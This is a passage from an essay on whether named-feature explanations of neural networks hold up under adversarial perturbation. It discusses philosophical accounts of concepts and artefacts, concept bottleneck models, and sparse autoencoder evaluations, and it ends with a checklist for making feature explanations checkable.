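Painting out the whiskers does distinguish the two networks if the experimenter records the margin, which falls by half in network A and by a twelfth in network B. Both still answer "cat", so someone who looked only at the label would wrongly conclude that whiskers didn't matter to either. The test also needs a control, such as painting over an equally large patch of cheek, because the paint itself may disturb the network. A cat with a smooth muzzle may be unlike anything in the training set, and Freiesleben and König note that networks with the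 same test accuracy can disagree widely about such images. Painting also removes any faint pattern that lay over the whiskers.

The invisible perturbation leaves the whiskers intact but changes both networks' output to "dog" by the same margin. This is the most dramatic of the three tests, but it does not show which network relied on whiskers in the original photograph.

The attack refutes the whisker explanation if it means that the network will label an image "cat" whenever it shows whiskers like these, but not if it means that whiskers contributed more than anything else to this answer, which remains true of network A. The second reading is the ordinary one. If a match lit because someone struck it, that explanation is true even though a wet match wouldn't have lit. So the attack leaves the whisker explanation partial. But people often want an explanation so they can predict what the network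 will do next, and for that they rely on the general rule, which is false.

The attack would be far more informative if the experimenter also checked whether the whisker measure had changed. If it is still 3, something else outweighed it and the explanation was incomplete. If it has dropped to zero while a person can still see every whisker, the unit or direction was measuring something other than whiskers, or whiskers along with something else, and the name was wrong. The fragility of InceptionV1's curve detectors shows that this could happen even with the best-understood units.

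### Artefacts or patterns closed to people

Philosophers have asked what the undescribed part of the explanation is. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, approaches this question through a puzzle by Nelson Goodman. A thing is "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but only "green" seems a sensible basis for predicting the colour of emeralds after that date, and it is surprisingly hard to say why. W. V. Quine answered that people evolved to notice properties such as greenness because tracking them helped their ancestors survive.

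Non-robust features don't have that recommendation, but Quine's answer doesn't show that they are bad guides either. Quine also expected mature sciences to outgrow people's natural sense of what resembles what. Buckner therefore takes seriously the idea that networks have found real patterns that human perception can't reach. Similarly, many birds have four types of colour-detecting cell where most people have three, so a potential mate may see vivid, real colours in plumage that looks dull to a person.

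The other possibility is that the patterns are artefacts, which Buckner defines as systematic, repeatable patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world. A train's horn, for example, seems to drop in pitch as it passes, although the horn itself doesn't change. In a mathematical example, the Gibbs phenomenon, smooth waves are added together to build a signal with a sudden jump. Their sum overshoots next to the jump, and adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump without removing it. The overshoot reliably shows where the jump is but gives the wrong height for the signal there. Artefacts can therefore be useful, and weather forecasters use the horn effect to measure how fast something is approaching. They can do this only because they know where the effect comes from. Buckner argues that deep learning needs a similar theory of its own artefacts.

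Buckner suggests starting with a taxonomy, and takes Goh's two constructions as its first entries. A robust feature mixed with static looks like an artefact, because the robust feature alone would do the job better. A sum of many weak patterns may be worth keeping. (Buckner describes this sum as robust, but in Goh's example it is still fragile.)

Another suggestion is triangulation, in which researchers apply many methods to the same data and trust the patterns that all of them find. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* later reported a similar test with four training methods, and each did best with its own patterns. By Buckner's standard, this is reason to suspect that the patterns are artefacts, but it doesn't confirm the suspicion, because a method can miss a real pattern. Agreement can also mislead, because methods that share a flaw can produce the same artefact.

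Whether the faint pattern is an artefact matters much more to a biologist who hopes to learn something about cats than to someone who wants to know why the network labelled the image "cat". Duede separates interpretations of the model from interpretations of the world it was trained on. The pattern raised the score either way, so a faithful explanation of the model can include it even if it is an artefact.

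### Something that does the work of a concept

Boge asks what a network has when one of its units seems to stand for whiskers. Boge adopts a modest account of concepts as fairly stable mental representations that an animal can revise and combine. A dog combines concepts in this way when it treats another dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat. Boge argues that networks instead have "functional concept proxies", which play the same causal role as concepts in some tasks but not in others.

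The generative network that Bau and colleagues studied provides evidence for both halves of the definition. Switching off its "tree" units removed trees, as one would expect if those units functioned as a concept. But other units in such networks produced greyish-violet smudges in pictures of bedrooms, and the researchers improved the pictures by switching those units off. Someone who understands what a bedroom is would not connect beds with violet smudges. Boge concludes that the network had learned which pixels tend to occur together, and that this is enough to draw a bed without knowing what one is.

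Boge reads adversarial examples in the same way. In training, the responses of hidden units become correlated with pixel patterns that people see as pandas or cats, and an attack breaks the correlation while leaving the animal visible. Boge finds it contrived to reply that the network has alien concepts of its own, and compares this to crediting a police officer with alien concepts because a wanted man got past him wearing a little make-up.

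This argument is weaker than it looks, because attacks on robust networks can change people's answers too. If being fooled by a modest change showed that a network lacked a concept, it would show that people lack some concepts too. The smudges are better evidence because they concern which things the network connects. Still, the idea of a proxy is useful even to someone who doubts the argument for it, because a unit is a proxy only relative to some set of tasks. Describing a unit as a whisker proxy, rather than saying it detects whiskers, gives readers a reason to ask where it stops working.

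Boge worries most about networks that succeed because they have found something real for which people have no concept. He calls such a network "Actually Smart Hans", in contrast to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from his trainer. Researchers use Clever Hans's name for networks that rely on shortcuts. In one study that Boge describes, a network learned to predict the swing of a simulated pendulum from its past positions, using three internal units. One unit tracked the damping and another the spring constant, while the third was barely active. The researchers could see this because they already knew which two quantities to plot the units against. With an unfamiliar system, they would have had no names for what the units tracked, however faithfully the units tracked it.

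### Did the field assume too much?

Freiesleben and König object that much of the field assumes networks learn human concepts, and then uses methods such as activation maximisation and network dissection to find out which unit holds which concept. They argue that a computed image with wing-like shapes doesn't establish that the unit stands for wings, because the image probably also contains small forms that people filter out. They cite work by Ilyas and colleagues as evidence for such forms.

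They are right that this was an assumption, and it is false if it means that each unit corresponds to one concept. But they go too far in saying that removing the "wing" neuron from a bird classifier makes little or no difference. That is often true of a single unit, and they give a reason. Dropout, a common training technique, switches off units at random, which penalises any network that depends too heavily on one of them. But when Bau and colleagues removed the 20 units that mattered most to a class, the network could barely recognise that class, so the causal role belongs to groups of units.

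Raez (2022) takes a similar middle position in *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*, arguing that there is evidence that networks can represent non-trivial relations between concepts, but that our ability to identify the concepts is severely limited. Some of the dispute also comes from ambiguity in the word "feature". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, distinguish the vehicle, which is the unit or direction inside the network, from the content, which is what it stands for in the world. The explanation "because of the whiskers" makes a claim about both, but an experimenter can establish that unit 212 raises the "cat" score without knowing what unit 212 stands for.

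### Networks built to be explained

One reply to Ilyas and colleagues is to accept their argument, train networks to be robust, and explain only those. Most of the faint patterns would then play no part in the explanations. But robust networks are less accurate and can still rely on shortcuts such as snow. Also, someone whose application was rejected by a standard network wants to know what that network did, and even a clear explanation of a more robust network wouldn't tell them.

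A concept bottleneck model goes further and builds the names into the model. Its first stage takes the photograph and gives a score between 0 and 1 to each item on a list that people wrote in advance, such as "whiskers", "pointed ears" and "floppy ears". Its second stage computes the label from those scores alone. The explanation is therefore part of how the model computes the label, and a person can test it by changing the whisker score by hand and seeing what happens to the label. Training requires photographs in which people have marked the listed items.

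The weakness is leakage, in which the scores carry information that their names don't describe. Suppose the first stage gives every whiskered animal a whisker score of about 0.9, but makes it 0.92 when a faint cat pattern is present and 0.88 when it isn't. A second stage that gives the score a large weight and sets its threshold at 0.90 can then tell cats from other whiskered animals. The printed explanation, "whiskers: 0.92", is true but misleading, because the faint pattern determined the label. Training the two stages together to get the label right rewards this kind of leakage.

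Rounding each score to 0 or 1 closes most of the gap, since 0.92 and 0.88 both become 1. If accuracy then drops from 90% to 75%, for example, the 15-point drop is a rough measure of how much the model depended on the decimals that rounding removed. But rounding doesn't change how the first stage computes the whisker score, so the bottleneck explains the label by that score without explaining the score itself. The first stage is an ordinary network, and a small attack may be able to push the whisker score from 0.9 to 0.1.

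### Taking the named quantity away

Other researchers leave the network as it is and intervene on it. Williams and colleagues argue that a good explanation of a mechanism shows how to change or control what the mechanism does, and that there need not be one correct way to divide a network into parts. A division that helps predict errors may be of little use for controlling outputs. On this view, an explanation is justified in naming whiskers if intervening on that feature has the effect the explanation predicts.

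The most convincing example in this literature comes from particle physics. According to Boge, Chang and colleagues trained networks to identify simulated collisions that involved a hypothetical new particle. They suspected that the networks had learned the particle's mass, which was not given to them. To test this, they reweighted the data so that the mass no longer helped to distinguish the two kinds of collision. In one simulation, the network's performance fell to chance. In another, it fell only partway, and reached chance only after the researchers also removed a second quantity, related to the angles at which particles scattered.

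This test measures how complete an explanation is, which pictures and heat maps cannot do. In the first simulation, "mass" accounted for everything the network could do. In the second, the remaining performance showed that a feature had not been named. Nobody has done the same test for cats. It would mean editing photographs until whiskers no longer predicted the label, then ears, then eyes, and recording how much accuracy remained once no part that people could name predicted the label. That accuracy would come from non-robust features and from any visible features that nobody had thought to list.

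### Sparse autoencoders and what they leave out

Sparse autoencoders are meant to produce a long list of named features for an existing network. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct a layer's response as closely as possible while keeping few directions active. Someone then names each direction by looking at the inputs that activate it.

The usual measure of success is explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always giving the average response. A reconstruction can score high on this measure while leaving out a faint feature with a large weight, so this kind of training can drop such features with little penalty. Suppose that the three features of network B are separate directions in a layer, with values of 3, 2 and 0.5. The squared length of the response is 9 + 4 + 0.25 = 13.25. A reconstruction that leaves out the faint pattern loses only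 0.25 of this, or about 2%, but it loses five sixths of the margin for "cat".

Even the directions an autoencoder finds may be the wrong ones. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial data from 3,200 known features packed into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four leading autoencoder designs on it. When some features were much more common than others, as they are in practice, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were the most common ones. When all features were equally common, one design recovered 99.9% of them, while another found 3 out of 3,200 and still explained about two thirds of the variance.

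Nobody knows the true features of real language models, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they fixed some components at random values or kept them close to random values.

| | Ordinary autoencoders | Partly random versions |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well the names fit | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a known concept with a few directions | 0.72 | 0.69 |
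| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row is the most worrying for anyone who hopes that interventions will settle what a feature means, because the partly random versions did just as well. But the comparison is a little unfair to the autoencoders. In one of the three random versions, each direction could move during training as long as its cosine similarity to its starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. A direction at that limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to its starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, so this version had room to learn quite a lot. The results show, as Korznikov and colleagues also conclude, that the standard tests are too easy to pass, but they don't show that the learned features are meaningless.

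The names in an explanation can also change when the input barely does. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, changed a single token (a word or part of a word) in short texts and compared the most active directions before and after. When they chose the token deliberately, only about 20% to 30% of the original directions were still among the most active. They could also switch off about 90% of the individual directions they targeted.

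Li and colleagues argue that the language model itself had barely changed. Simple classifiers applied to the model's own responses could still detect, for instance, whether a request was harmful, and their miss rate rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. This is evidence that the responses still carried the broad topic of each text, but many finer details could have changed. If they did, the autoencoder's output was correct to change too. A one-token change to a text of 10 or 20 tokens is also much larger than an invisible perturbation of a photograph.

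Their synonym test is harder to dismiss, because a synonym barely changes the meaning. Replacing one word with a synonym removed 27% to 34% of the directions from the list, but it never switched off any of the strongly active directions the researchers tracked. The instability seems to be mostly among weakly active directions, which easily move on and off the list. An explanation that names the top few features may therefore still hold after rewording, though not after a deliberate attack.

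There is less evidence on images. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) trained autoencoders on DINOv2 and found that their features performed competitively on images from outside the training distribution, so they seem to capture something general. This doesn't show that the features are stable under attack. In Gorton and Lewis's ResNet, a PGD attack nearly tripled the number of active directions, so an explanation that named each one would be nearly three times as long.

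Superposition is one reason for this. Stevinson and colleagues point out that an attacker can activate overlapping features in combinations that never occur in natural data. Even a direction correctly named "whiskers" can then be active when the image contains no whiskers.

### What a checkable explanation would report

None of this makes it pointless to name features, but a bare name is too little to check. Someone who says that a network called a photograph "cat" because of the whiskers should also report:

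1. Which unit, group of units or direction measures the whiskers, and what else activates it, including at weak levels of response.
2. How much the score changed when the whiskers were removed from the image, and how much it changed when an equally large patch was removed elsewhere.
3. How much accuracy remains when all the named features are gone, and how much when only they are left.
4. Which changes to the image the explanation survives, with the norm, the budget and the attack, and whether the whisker measure itself held steady.
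5. How well random directions, or a second network trained from a different start, do on the same tests.

Suppose, as an invented example, that researchers tested a network on 1,000 photographs of cats. Painting out the whiskers lowered the margin for "cat" by 30% on average, compared with 4% for painting out a patch of cheek. With the whiskers, ears and eyes all painted out, the network still answered "cat" for 55% of the photographs. An attack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2 levels changed 80% of the answers, while the whisker measure fell by less than 5%. A reader could conclude from these figures that whiskers matter to this network, that it can often recognize a cat without any of the named parts, and that small changes can easily fool it through something other than the whisker measure.
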